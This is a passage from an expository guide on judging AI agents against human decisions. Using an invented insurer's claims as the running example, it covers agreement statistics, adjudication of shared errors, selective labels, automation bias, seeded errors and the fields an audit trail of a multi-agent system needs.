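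Critics often object that the insurer's mix of claims unfairly lowers its kappa. Suppose the two sides still differed on 35 claims each way, but agreed on paying 465 and refusing 465. Agreement would still be 93%, but kappa would be 0.86 instead of 0.26. Statisticians call this difference the kappa paradox.

In an extreme example from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored conversations, and 97% of their scores on one measure were identical, yet kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation got the top score, and the few lower scores coincided no more often than chance would predict.

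The objection is only partly right. A program that always recommends "pay" would match the handlers on 95% of claims, two percentage points more than the agents do, but its kappa would be 0. The agents' kappa is low because they and the handlers mostly refuse different claims, which is a real weakness.

Kappa can be high even when the mix is lopsided. Most of the 30 codes in the security study were absent from most tickets, so the two coders would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance. Their kappa was still 0.965 because they hardly ever differed.

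Kappa should be interpreted cautiously when one answer is rare, because it then depends on very few claims. If ten of the 70 mismatches, five in each direction, had been joint refusals, agreement would have risen by only one percentage point, to 94%, but kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.42. Even if the 1,000 claims are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the original kappa runs from about 0.14 to 0.38.

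### Gwet's AC1 and agreement per class

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, Gwet blames the paradox on kappa's formula for chance agreement. AC1 keeps the rest of the formula and replaces that term. With K possible answers, and π_k as the average share of answer k across the two sides, it is:

p_e = [1 / (K − 1)] × the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over all answers

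For the claims, AC1's chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.93 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.92. For the security tickets, where no answer is as common, AC1 is 0.52 and kappa is 0.50.

The two measures are so far apart on the claims because they use different chance terms. Two sides who sorted claims at random in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, which is kappa's chance term, and disagree 9.5% of the time, which is AC1's. As the mix becomes more lopsided, kappa's chance term grows and AC1's shrinks. The program that always recommends "pay" therefore scores 0.95 on AC1, higher than the agents that read the claims, so an insurer that relied on AC1 alone would prefer the program.

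*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which several people each chose between two answers, and AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa. It also cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and so measures something else. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate", don't apply to AC1.

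A simpler alternative is to calculate agreement separately for each answer. Vanbelle and colleagues give the formula, which doubles the number of joint refusals and divides by all the refusals on both sides:

- Agreement on "refuse": 2 × 15 / (50 + 50) = 30%
- Agreement on "pay": 2 × 915 / (950 + 950) = 96.3%

By chance alone, these rates would be 5% and 95%. The overall rate of 93% is their average, weighted by how common each answer is. It therefore depends almost entirely on agreement on "pay". On the security tickets, agreement was 81% for "malicious", 70% for "benign" and only 45% for "uncertain".

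For this insurer, the most useful figures are the full table and the 30%. Wrong refusals harm customers most, and the 30% shows that handlers and agents seldom choose the same claims to refuse. Readers can calculate every other measure from the table.

Kappa works well for comparing several people or workflows on the same cases, provided that each answer is fairly common. If handlers refuse 30% of flood claims and 3% of theft claims, kappa is a poor way to compare the two types, because the difference in refusal rates alone can change it.

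AC1 is useful for checking whether people apply a label consistently when almost every item gets the same label and the exceptions don't matter much. It should appear alongside kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reports this practice in recent language-processing studies with very unbalanced labels.

### How often two people agree on the same cases

Whether a 93% agreement rate is good depends on how often two handlers would agree with each other on the same claims the agents judged. The claims must be the same because difficult ones lower agreement for everyone. If agents and handlers agree on 70% of disputed storm claims, and two handlers agree on 90% of broken-window claims, the gap may come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

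Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, made this comparison for an agent that sorts patients' home readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. Three clinicians from a group of six judged each reading. The researchers concluded that the agent agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

The agent matched the clinicians' majority verdict on 69.4% of readings. The rate at which two clinicians matched each other should be compared with the agent's rate of agreement with a single clinician, not with this figure, because a majority vote smooths out individual clinicians' unusual judgements. The researchers also left out tied readings, which were probably among the hardest.

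The study's results also warrant caution because the clinicians worked from prepared summaries, while the agent searched the patients' records itself. In addition, most of the researchers work for AnsibleHealth, the company that developed the agent.

Agreement between people is a benchmark for an agent's agreement rate but not an upper limit, because an agent can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two handlers each depart from the insurer's usual practice on a random 10% of claims, and an agent does so on a random 2%. The handlers match each other on 82% of claims, but the agent matches each handler on about 88%.

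The baseline rate of agreement between people also depends on which people are compared. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose an action in the same 50 cases. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82%, and agreement between a language model and a physician ranged from 28% to 76%. A hospital that asked only two of these physicians could have gotten a baseline as low as 38% or as high as 82%.

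One person whose judgments differ from the others' can also lower the average agreement rate. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. On average, two obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings. One obstetrician calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others call between 30% and 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, the average rises to 88%. An organisation that publishes only the average would hide this effect.

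Sometimes an AI agrees with human raters clearly less than they agree with each other. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers rated the relevance of 280 papers and reached a kappa of only 0.31 with each other. ChatGPT's kappa with one researcher was −0.01, and Claude's with the other was 0.17. Because each model was compared with a different researcher, these figures don't establish which model was better.

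*Trace2Eval* (2026) avoids that problem in its test of an agent that grades other agents' work. It calculates the grading agent's kappa with each of two people, then compares the average with the kappa between the two people. The insurer could do the same by giving a random sample of claims to two handlers who don't see the recommendations. The security study has no figure for agreement between analysts, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have matched the first on more than 67% of tickets. Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some of the tickets.

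### When a few people supply most of the cases

The usual 95% interval for 72 matches in 108 tickets is about 58% to 76%. It assumes the tickets are independent, but three analysts supplied 100 of them. If one of those analysts tends to accept whatever the agent drafts, that habit affects dozens of tickets.

A standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which this kind of clustering inflates the variance of a rate. If m is the number of tickets from each analyst, N the total, and ρ the correlation between two tickets from the same analyst, then:

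design effect = 1 + ρ × (sum of m² / N − 1)

For these analysts, the sum of m² divided by N is 34. Banstola and colleagues don't report ρ, but even a small value such as 0.05 would give a design effect of 1 + 0.05 × 33 = 2.65. The 108 tickets would then hold about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 52% and 81%.

Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because its formula works well only with many analysts. A simple additional check is to recalculate the rate with each analyst left out in turn. If leaving out one analyst changes the rate a lot, the rate mostly reflects that person's habits, and collecting more tickets from the same three analysts won't correct this.

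*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers gave 15 chatbots the same 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked how urgently each person needed care. In 23 of their 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots rated the case as less urgent than it was. Treating the 415 answers as independent would give an interval of roughly 4% to 8%. The researchers' interval, which accounted for the repeated chatbots and related cases, was 1.8% to 15.9%.

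### Case types and agent versions

An overall rate can fall while the agents get better at every kind of claim. Suppose the insurer replaces version 1.3 of its workflow with version 1.4 just before a stormy winter brings in more complex claims:

| | Matches on simple claims | Matches on complex claims | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.3 | 760 of 800 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
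| Version 1.4 | 388 of 400 (97%) | 450 of 600 (75%) | 838 of 1,000 (84%) |

Version 1.4 matches the handlers more often on both simple and complex claims, but its overall rate is six points lower because it received three times as many complex claims. To compare the versions fairly, the insurer can apply the same mix to both. With 80% simple claims, version 1.4 would have a rate of 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 75% = 92.6%, compared with 90% for version 1.3.

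The insurer should choose the claim types in advance and keep them fairly broad. In a group of 12 claims, a single mismatch moves the rate by about eight points. If the insurer checks 20 types, it should also expect about one to look unusual at the 5% level by chance.

Pooling the two versions would give 87%, a rate neither version achieved. The insurer also can't assume that a newer version will agree more often. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots from four model families and found that accuracy changed by −5.4, −2.7, +6.8 and +25.0 percentage points. If the insurer upgrades the model behind an agent, it should start a new count.

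In the security centre, the agent ran under overlapping versions of its instructions: the original on 38 tickets, a revised set on 15, and instructions the analysts had written themselves on 55. The revision changed only the report's layout, so it may have had little effect on verdicts. The analysts' own instructions could include their investigation routines, so agreement on those 55 tickets is partly agreement with a method the analyst had chosen.

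Analysts also ran 14 tickets through the agent more than once, nine of them under different instructions. On another occasion, an analyst told the agent what conclusion to reach. If handlers can rerun a claim until they like the answer, and the log keeps only the last answer, the agreement rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. The insurer should count the first recommendation for each claim and log any later ones separately.

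## What agreement shows about who was right

A shared error counts as a match, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how accurate the insurer's agents are. But if the insurer has some idea of how often its handlers are right, it can use the rate to estimate limits on the agents' accuracy.

### The limits that agreement sets

In the insurer's 1,000 paired records, handlers and agents agreed on 93% of claims and disagreed on the other 70. Because the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", exactly one side was right on each of those 70. If the handlers were right on 90% of all the claims, they made 100 errors.

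The agents' accuracy is highest if they were right in all 70 disagreements. The handlers then made 70 of their 100 errors in those cases. The agents agreed with them on the other 30, so the agents made 30 errors and their accuracy is 97%. The agents' accuracy is lowest if the handlers were right in all 70 disagreements. The agents then agreed with all 100 of the handlers' errors and made 70 more of their own, which gives them 170 errors and an accuracy of 83%.

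The same reasoning works for any two-way decision. Let q be the agreement rate, h the human's accuracy and a the agent's. Let u be the share of all cases where the two disagree and the human is right. Both are right on h − u of the cases, and the agent alone is right on 1 − q − u, so:

a = (h − u) + (1 − q − u) = h + 1 − q − 2u

The share u can't exceed the disagreement rate, 1 − q, or the human's accuracy, h. It can't be negative, and it can't be below h − q, because the agreed cases can hold at most q of the human's right answers. Putting these extremes into the equation gives:

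|q + h − 1| ≤ a ≤ 1 − |q − h|

Perfect agents would match these handlers on exactly 90% of claims, because they would differ on the 10% that the handlers got wrong. An agreement rate of 93% therefore proves that the agents make mistakes. If the insurer adjusted its agents until they matched the handlers on every claim, the agents would be right 90% of the time and would repeat all the handlers' errors.

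Few organisations know h precisely. If the insurer knows only that its handlers are right on 85% to 95% of claims, the agents' accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 100%.

With three or more possible answers, both sides can be wrong and still disagree. The limits on the agent's accuracy are the same as with two answers if the agreement rate and the human's accuracy add up to at least 100%. If they add up to less, the lower limit is zero. In the university security centre, where the verdicts matched on 67% of tickets, the agent's accuracy would be between 57% and 77% if the analysts were right 90% of the time.

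### Errors that both sides share

A range of 14 percentage points is too wide for most purposes, so someone has to judge individual claims. Judging only the 70 disagreements would miss any errors that the handler and the agent share. If the handlers made 100 errors, at least 30 of them must be among the 930 agreements, even if the handler was wrong in every disagreement.

Suppose a senior adjudicator reviews all 70 disagreements and finds the agents wrong in 40 and the handler wrong in 30. On this evidence alone, the agents made 40 errors in 1,000 claims. The adjudicator then reviews a random 93 of the 930 agreements, one in ten, and finds that both sides were wrong in seven. Each of the seven stands for ten agreed claims:

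| | Claims | Reviewed | Found in review | Estimated agent errors | Estimated handler errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 70 | 70 | Agents wrong in 40, handler in 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Agreements | 930 | 93 | Both wrong in 7 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 163 | | 110 | 100 |

The estimate is 110 agent errors, not 40, and the agents' accuracy falls from an apparent 96% to 89%.

This estimate is rough because seven is a small number. The 95% interval is roughly 75 to 175 agent errors per 1,000 claims, and even the low end is nearly twice the figure from the disagreements alone. All of the uncertainty comes from the agreements, since the adjudicator reviewed every disagreement. To reduce the margin to about 20 errors either way, the adjudicator would have to review about 360 agreements.

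Reviewing only the disagreements does show whether the agents or the handlers made more errors. Shared errors add the same number to both sides, so the agents made ten more errors than the handlers on these 1,000 claims, however many they shared. That difference may not hold for future claims, because if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would still split 70 disagreements at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time.

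Only 15 of the 930 agreements are joint refusals, so a random sample of 93 would probably include just one or two. A shared wrong refusal is the error that harms a customer most, so it makes sense for the insurer to review all 15 and sample the 915 joint payments, with a separate weight for each group.

Adjudicators make mistakes too, and weighting magnifies the effect of those they make on agreements. If the adjudicator wrongly faults 3% of sound decisions, two or three of the seven errors found in the sample are false alarms, which become more than 25 after weighting. A second adjudicator should therefore check the whole sample. Rechecking only the seven faulted claims could lower the estimate but not raise it, because it would not catch errors the first adjudicator missed.

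### The same mistake in diagnostic testing

Laboratories have argued for decades about discrepant analysis, in which a laboratory runs a new test and a comparison method on every specimen, then runs a confirmatory test only where the two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), published when the technique was in wide use, calculates the resulting bias and finds that it usually makes the new test look better than it is.

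The technique was introduced for a sensible reason. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains that a new test may detect infections that the reference test misses, and a simple comparison would count those detections as errors. An insurer whose agents are better than its handlers has the same problem, because a simple comparison would count the agents' recommendations as errors where the agents were right and the handlers were wrong.

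The second review is flawed if the insurer treats every agreed answer as correct and credits the agents with each disagreement that the adjudicator decides in their favour, because their score then starts at 93% and can only rise. An adjudicator who tossed a coin would decide about 35 of the 70 disagreements for the agents and raise their score to about 96.5%.

McAdam (2000) made the point to microbiologists with a hypothetical example in *Discrepant Analysis*. Hadgu (2000) endorsed his conclusion in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. The US Food and Drug Administration calls the practice discrepant resolution, and devoted an appendix to its problems in its 2007 guidance for test makers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

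Researchers still use this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further testing of 62 results on which the new test and the comparison method differed. In one specimen, the comparison method had found *E. coli* and the new test had not. Another test also came back negative, and the researchers changed the result from a false negative to a true negative. That change may well be correct, but the new test's agreement on positive specimens rose to 95.3% even though 34 of the 62 discrepancies stayed unresolved.

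When no reliable reference exists, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, so that readers don't mistake a comparison between two imperfect tests for a measure of accuracy. The insurer can do the same by reporting agreement on "pay" and on "refuse", and using the word "accuracy" only for adjudicated claims.

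### Two comparisons from telehealth

In 2025, two research teams compared AI recommendations with clinicians' decisions in online urgent care. Only one team, from the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai and the technology company K Health, reviewed any of the cases where the AI and the clinician agreed.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examines a virtual clinic where software questions patients by structured chat before a video visit. The software combines machine-learning models with rules from medical guidelines to recommend a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The researchers counted a visit as a match only if the physician's decisions agreed with the software on all of these, including the dose of any drug. By this rule, 262 of 461 visits (56.8%) matched.

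The adjudicators reviewed all 199 mismatches and a random 85 of the 262 matches, and each reviewed match counted 3.08 times in the results. Two physicians from a group of four independently scored each visit, rating both the software's recommendations and the treating physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores were more than one level apart, a third physician joined them to discuss the case.

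The adjudicators rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated the software potentially harmful in 2.8% and the physicians in 4.6%. Merging the four scores into two gives a clearer view of shared errors. Here "poor" means inadequate or potentially harmful:

| | Physician acceptable | Physician poor |
|---|---|---|
| Software acceptable | 70.9% | 15.2% |
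| Software poor | 8.3% | 5.4% |

The software's recommendation was poor in 13.7% of visits, and in about two-fifths of those the physician's decision was also poor. A study that counted the software's poor recommendations only when the physician did well would have put their rate at 8.3% of visits.

The software's ten-point advantage is doubtful for several reasons. The adjudicators could tell which answers came from the software by their format. Their top score required adherence to guidelines, and the software had guideline rules built in. They also found many of the mismatches hard to judge, and 114 of the 199 needed a third physician. Zeltzer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, but they calculated it on the final scores, after any discussion. It therefore probably overstates how much the adjudicators agreed on their own.

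The choice of visits favoured the software too. The study covered only symptoms on which the software had done well before, and left out 133 visits in which it withheld most or all of its recommendations because its confidence was low. But only the physicians could respond to things that patients first mentioned on the video call.

K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted and analysed data and took part in the adjudication. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, though Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic.

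The second study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), examined a true multi-agent system. It covered 500 consecutive visits from one week in March 2025 to Doctronic, a service with more than 100 agents based on language models. The agents interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received the note and then saw the patient by video.

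A language model compared the two notes from each visit. It found that the first-listed diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 visits (81%) and that the treatment plans were compatible in 496 (99.2%). One physician then reviewed the mismatched diagnoses, which the paper puts at 97, although 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95:

| Physician's finding | Visits |
|---|---|
| The agents' note was better | 35 |
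| The clinician's note was better | 9 |
| The diagnoses were in fact the same | 36 |
| Impossible to say which was better | 17 |

The abstract describes the diagnoses as equivalent in all the visits where neither side was better, but in 17 of those visits the physician could not decide. The diagnoses were the same in 36 of them, which suggests that the language model was too strict and that diagnoses matched in about 88% of visits.

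Nobody adjudicated the matches, so the study has no estimate of shared errors. These could be fairly common, because the clinicians had the agents' note before the visit. In all four pairs of notes that the paper prints, the clinician's history begins by referring to the intake. In one pair, the agents had ranked a viral sore throat first. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, decided to treat for strep, and then recorded reviewing the intake's plan of care with the patient. The language model classed the diagnoses as different and the plans as compatible. That is defensible, since the agents' plan included an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep, but it shows how broadly "compatible" can be applied.

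Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, say that their findings show agreement, not accuracy, and that the clinicians may have been drawn towards the agents' view. Their reviewing physician couldn't be kept blind because the agents' notes had a recognisable style. An insurer can avoid this problem by having the agents and the handlers enter their answer and main reason in the same short form, and showing the adjudicator only that form and the claim file.

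The 81% and 56.8% agreement rates don't show which system was better, because the first required a match on one diagnosis and the second required a match on every part of the treatment.

### Outcomes that appear for only some decisions

An adjudicator relies on a case file, which may be wrong. Later outcomes are often better evidence, but the decision can determine whether anyone observes them.

Suppose the insurer sends a contractor to repair the damage on every claim it pays, and the contractor reports the cause within weeks. Case 2044 is a claim for a soaked kitchen wall. The agents attribute the damage to a burst pipe and recommend "pay". The handler suspects a slow leak, which the policy excludes, and refuses the claim. No contractor opens the wall, so unless the customer appeals, nobody finds out whether the agents or the handler was right.

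This is the selective labels problem: a human decision determines which cases get a known outcome. It can distort a comparison badly. In the insurer's 70 disagreements, the handler paid 35 claims that the agents would have refused, and refused 35 that the agents would have paid. The 40 agent errors might be divided like this:

| | Agents wrong | Handler wrong | Contractor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
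| Agents "refuse", handler pays | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Agents "pay", handler refuses | 15 | 20 | No |

Judged by the contractors' reports alone, the agents were wrong in 25 of 35 disagreements (71%). Across all 70 disagreements they were wrong in 57%, and they were right more often than not on the claims that handlers refused. Collecting more reports would not correct this bias, because the new ones would also come only from paid claims. The direct remedy is to have contractors inspect a random sample of refused claims as well.

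Where that is impossible, randomising who sees the recommendation can solve part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that a randomised display reveals how the recommendations change the number of wrong decisions, even when nobody can count the wrong decisions in either group. An invented example for the insurer shows how this works:

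| Per 1,000 claims | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 880 | 870 | −10 |
| Invalid claims paid | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Claims refused | 60 | 85 | +25 |

The insurer doesn't know how many of the 60 or the 85 refusals were wrong, but it can estimate the difference. The draw puts about the same number of valid claims in each group, and a valid claim is either paid or refused. If handlers paid ten fewer valid claims when they saw the recommendation, they must have refused about ten more. Wrong payments fell by 15 and wrong refusals rose by about ten, so showing the recommendation reduced errors by about five per 1,000 claims.

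Not every error is equally serious. If a wrong refusal counts as ℓ times as bad as a wrong payment, the change in the total cost of errors is:

change in invalid claims paid − ℓ × change in valid claims paid = −15 + 10ℓ

Showing the recommendations is worthwhile here only if ℓ is below 1.5, so an insurer that considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong payment should hide them.

The proof makes a few assumptions. Every case must have some chance of being assigned to either group, and the assignment must not depend on anything that also affects the decision or the outcome, except facts that the analyst has recorded and adjusts for. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the human's decision. This would fail if, for example, a handler told a customer that the computer had recommended refusal and the customer withdrew the claim as a result. A recommendation shown on one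 case must also not affect decisions on another.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either sets cash bail or releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from the person's age and criminal history. The assessment is a fixed formula, far simpler than an AI agent, but the judge is in the same position as the handler. The researchers counted cash bail as an error if the person would not have been arrested for a new crime after release on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if a new arrest followed.

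When the judge did not see the formula's recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing them raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The study detected no improvement in the judge's decisions. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, and neither did the share of needless cash bail or of releases followed by a new arrest.

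The researchers also asked how the formula would have done without a judge. A judge made every decision in the trial, and nobody knows what would have happened if the people who had to post cash bail had been released on a signature bond instead. The data therefore give only an upper and a lower limit on the difference between the formula and the judge, and these limits tend to be closer together when the two agree more often.

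They were still close enough to support some conclusions. The formula would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable if needless bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the formula was not clearly preferable at any weighting the researchers tried. The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a now old language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. All these results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

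### How visible advice raises agreement

Agreement rose in the court trial but accuracy did not, because each time a handler switches to the agents' answer, agreement goes up by one claim, whether or not the agents were right. The number of correct decisions goes up by one only if they were right, and in a two-way decision it goes down by one if they were wrong.

Suppose handlers who can't see the agents' recommendations disagree with them on 100 of 1,000 claims, with each side right on 50. When the handlers can see the recommendations, they switch to the agents' answer on 30 of those claims, 15 they would have got right and 15 they would have got wrong. Agreement rises from 90% to 93%, but the handlers make the same number of errors.

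The agents' recommendations have not changed, but their errors among the disagreements fall from 50 to 35 because handlers have now adopted the other 15, making them shared errors. An insurer that reviews only disagreements would wrongly conclude that its agents had improved.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the available evidence points elsewhere. Measuring it requires knowing the person's answer before they saw the machine's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, specialists and trainee doctors diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they adopted the AI's answer in 395 of these (79.2%).

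Most of that deference was justified, because 379 of the 395 adopted answers were correct. The published counts also allow a rough version of the earlier split for handlers who decide first. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer at least 84% of the time. When the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor ended up with a wrong answer in 13 assessments, or about 30% of the time.

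Doctors changed a further 33 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing that the AI agreed with their original answer. Wrong advice can't explain these changes, so the study's total of 46 correct diagnoses that became wrong overstates the harm from bad advice. Experience seems to have made the doctors more sceptical. Professors adopted the AI's differing answer in 65.8% of cases, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents.

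The experiment produced few cases of wrong advice because the AI was usually right, and a trial can easily produce none. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised study of 121 clinicians assessing sore throats by telehealth, in which the AI's advice was meant to always be correct. The advice helped, but as the review points out, the study can't show how the clinicians would have done with wrong advice.

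### Seeded errors and decision times

The insurer can create the missing cases by seeding, which means deliberately showing handlers some wrong recommendations. It takes claims whose right answer is certain, gives each a wrong recommendation, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. If handlers override 35 of 50 seeded errors, they catch 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%.

The insurer can find out how much of the remaining 30% is automation bias by giving the same 50 claims to other handlers with no recommendation. If those handlers get 10% wrong, the wrong advice accounts for about 20 of those 30 percentage points.

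Seeded claims should be old ones under new names, or the software must stop any decision on them before it reaches a customer. Handlers should know that the insurer seeds claims, but not which ones. Seeded claims must also be rare, because a handler who sees one every morning will check more carefully than usual. The log should mark seeded claims, and the agreement rate should exclude them.

The hardest part is making the seeded errors resemble real ones. If an agent recommends refusing a claim because the customer has no policy, and the policy number is at the top of the screen, the error is too easy to spot to be a useful test. A better seed is a misread date like the one in case 2041, with a plausible explanation built on it. The seeds can be checked by comparing how often handlers catch them with how often they catch real errors, as estimated from the weighted review. In the worked example,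 the agents made an estimated 110 errors and the handlers overrode 40 of them, or 36%. If the same handlers catch 70% of the seeded errors, the seeds are probably too easy.

Checking decision times costs less and can be done for every claim. The insurer can look for approvals made too soon after the recommendation appeared for the handler to have read the file in between. Eight seconds, for example, is not enough to read a form, an invoice and a page of photographs. A long decision time is weaker evidence that the handler did read the file, because a handler who took twenty minutes may have spent them on the phone about another claim. Some handlers with short times may have read the file before the recommendation appeared, so the insurer should check those times against the list of documents opened.

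Many claims are simple, so a fast approval can still be correct. The insurer can check whether fast approvals contain more errors by treating them as a separate group in the weighted review. If 200 of the 930 agreements took under 15 seconds, the adjudicator might review 60 of those and 60 of the other 730, and weight each group by its own sampling rate. If shared errors are three times as common among the fast approvals, handlers are probably accepting recommendations they haven't checked.

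## What a multi-agent audit trail must contain

Adjudication can show that the agents were wrong about a claim, but not which agent made the error. To identify that agent, the insurer needs a trace of the run. It has to choose the trace's fields in advance because it can't record afterward what an agent read.

The hamel.dev guide *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) recommends giving each request an identifier and logging every message with that identifier, its source and its position in the sequence. Such a log records the order of the messages but not the input each agent had when it wrote its message, and some errors can't be explained without that input.

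### The record, field by field

The table lists the fields the insurer needs, with entries from case 2041, the burst pipe whose date the extraction agent misread.

| Field | Entry for case 2041 | Question with no answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | 2041 | Which handler's decision belongs with this run? |
| Run identifier | 2041-1 | If the agents processed the claim twice, which run did the handler see? |
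| Step number, and the steps it follows | Step 4, after steps 1 to 3 | Did the policy agent have the invoice when it compared the dates? |
| Agent name and version | Policy agent, version 1.3 | Did the errors begin when the insurer changed this agent? |
| Model name, version and settings | The model that answered at step 4 | Did the supplier change the model underneath the agent? |
| Prompt version | Policy prompt 7 | Did the agent's instructions include checking dates against each other? |
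| Full input | The exact text the model received at step 4 | What information did the agent have? |
| Output | "Not covered: loss before cover began" | What did the agent conclude? |
| Tool call and result | Step 3: policy lookup, which returned 15 March 2026 | Did the start date come from the database, or did the agent invent it? |
| Handoff | The text the policy agent sent and the text the recommendation agent received | Did anything get lost on the way? |
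| Handler's view | The screen as the handler saw it | Could the handler have spotted the error without opening the file? |
| Decision | Pay, 10:40, with the reason | Did the handler accept the recommendation? |

The audit trail must record each agent's prompt version because it can change the diagnosis of an error. At step 4, the policy agent failed to flag that the emergency plumber came thirty days after the supposed burst. If its instructions were only to compare the dates with the start of cover, the agent followed them and the insurer should fix the prompt. If the prompt also included an instruction to check the dates against each other, the agent failed to follow it.

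The audit trail needs to record both the model requested and the model that responded, because software often requests a model by a general name and the supplier decides which version to run. The OpenTelemetry draft has separate fields for the two, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as its examples. An insurer that logs only the requested model could miss a change of model mid-month.

The log should store the result of each tool call as well as the request. Suppose an agent looks up a policy's start date in April, and someone corrects the date in May. A reviewer who repeats the lookup in June will get a different answer and may conclude that the agent misread the date.

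Clock times are a poor substitute for step numbers because two agents may run at once, or on servers whose clocks differ by a second. If the trace lists the earlier steps that each step used, a reviewer doesn't have to guess the order from the times.

### A handoff that cuts off a sentence

Case 2045 is a claim for a rotten bathroom floor. The policy agent writes a long report, which quotes the policy wording and ends with the finding that the damage is covered. To save money, the software that passes reports between agents keeps only the first 2,000 characters:

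| Record | Text |
|---|---|
| Policy agent's output | "[…] The leak was gradual. The policy excludes gradual leaks. This does not apply to hidden leaks reported within 30 days. The customer reported this one after four. Covered." |
| Recommendation agent's input | "[…] The leak was gradual. The policy excludes gradual leaks." |
| Recommendation agent's output | "Refuse. The policy excludes gradual leaks." |

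The policy agent's report is correct. The recommendation agent's answer follows from the text it received, and its statement about the policy is true. The error comes from the software between them, which cut off the exception.

If the insurer logs only outputs, a reviewer will see "covered" followed by "refuse" and conclude that the recommendation agent ignored another agent's finding. The insurer may then rewrite the recommendation agent's prompt, which won't help. The fault will also be hard to reproduce, because it affects only reports over 2,000 characters, which probably come from the more complex claims.

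A trace can record inputs and still fail to show this fault. The trace of case 2041 shown earlier lists the input of step 5 as "Output of step 4". That shorthand is accurate only if the software passes on the whole text, so it would be false for case 2045. The log has to contain the text that reached the model, captured after any trimming.

### How much the missing fields matter

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much harder it is to find the source of a failure when these fields are missing. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, drawn from 380 runs in all:

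| System | How it works | Tasks | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | Research and web questions | 85 |
| Magentic-One | One agent directs a fixed team of specialists | Research and web questions | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent with planning and tool-use components | Repairing software | 44 |

The researchers captured the runs by placing a small program between each system and its language model. The program forwarded every request and reply and kept a copy of both, along with the tool calls and results it could observe. The agents' own code did not need to change. Each trace also has metadata, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

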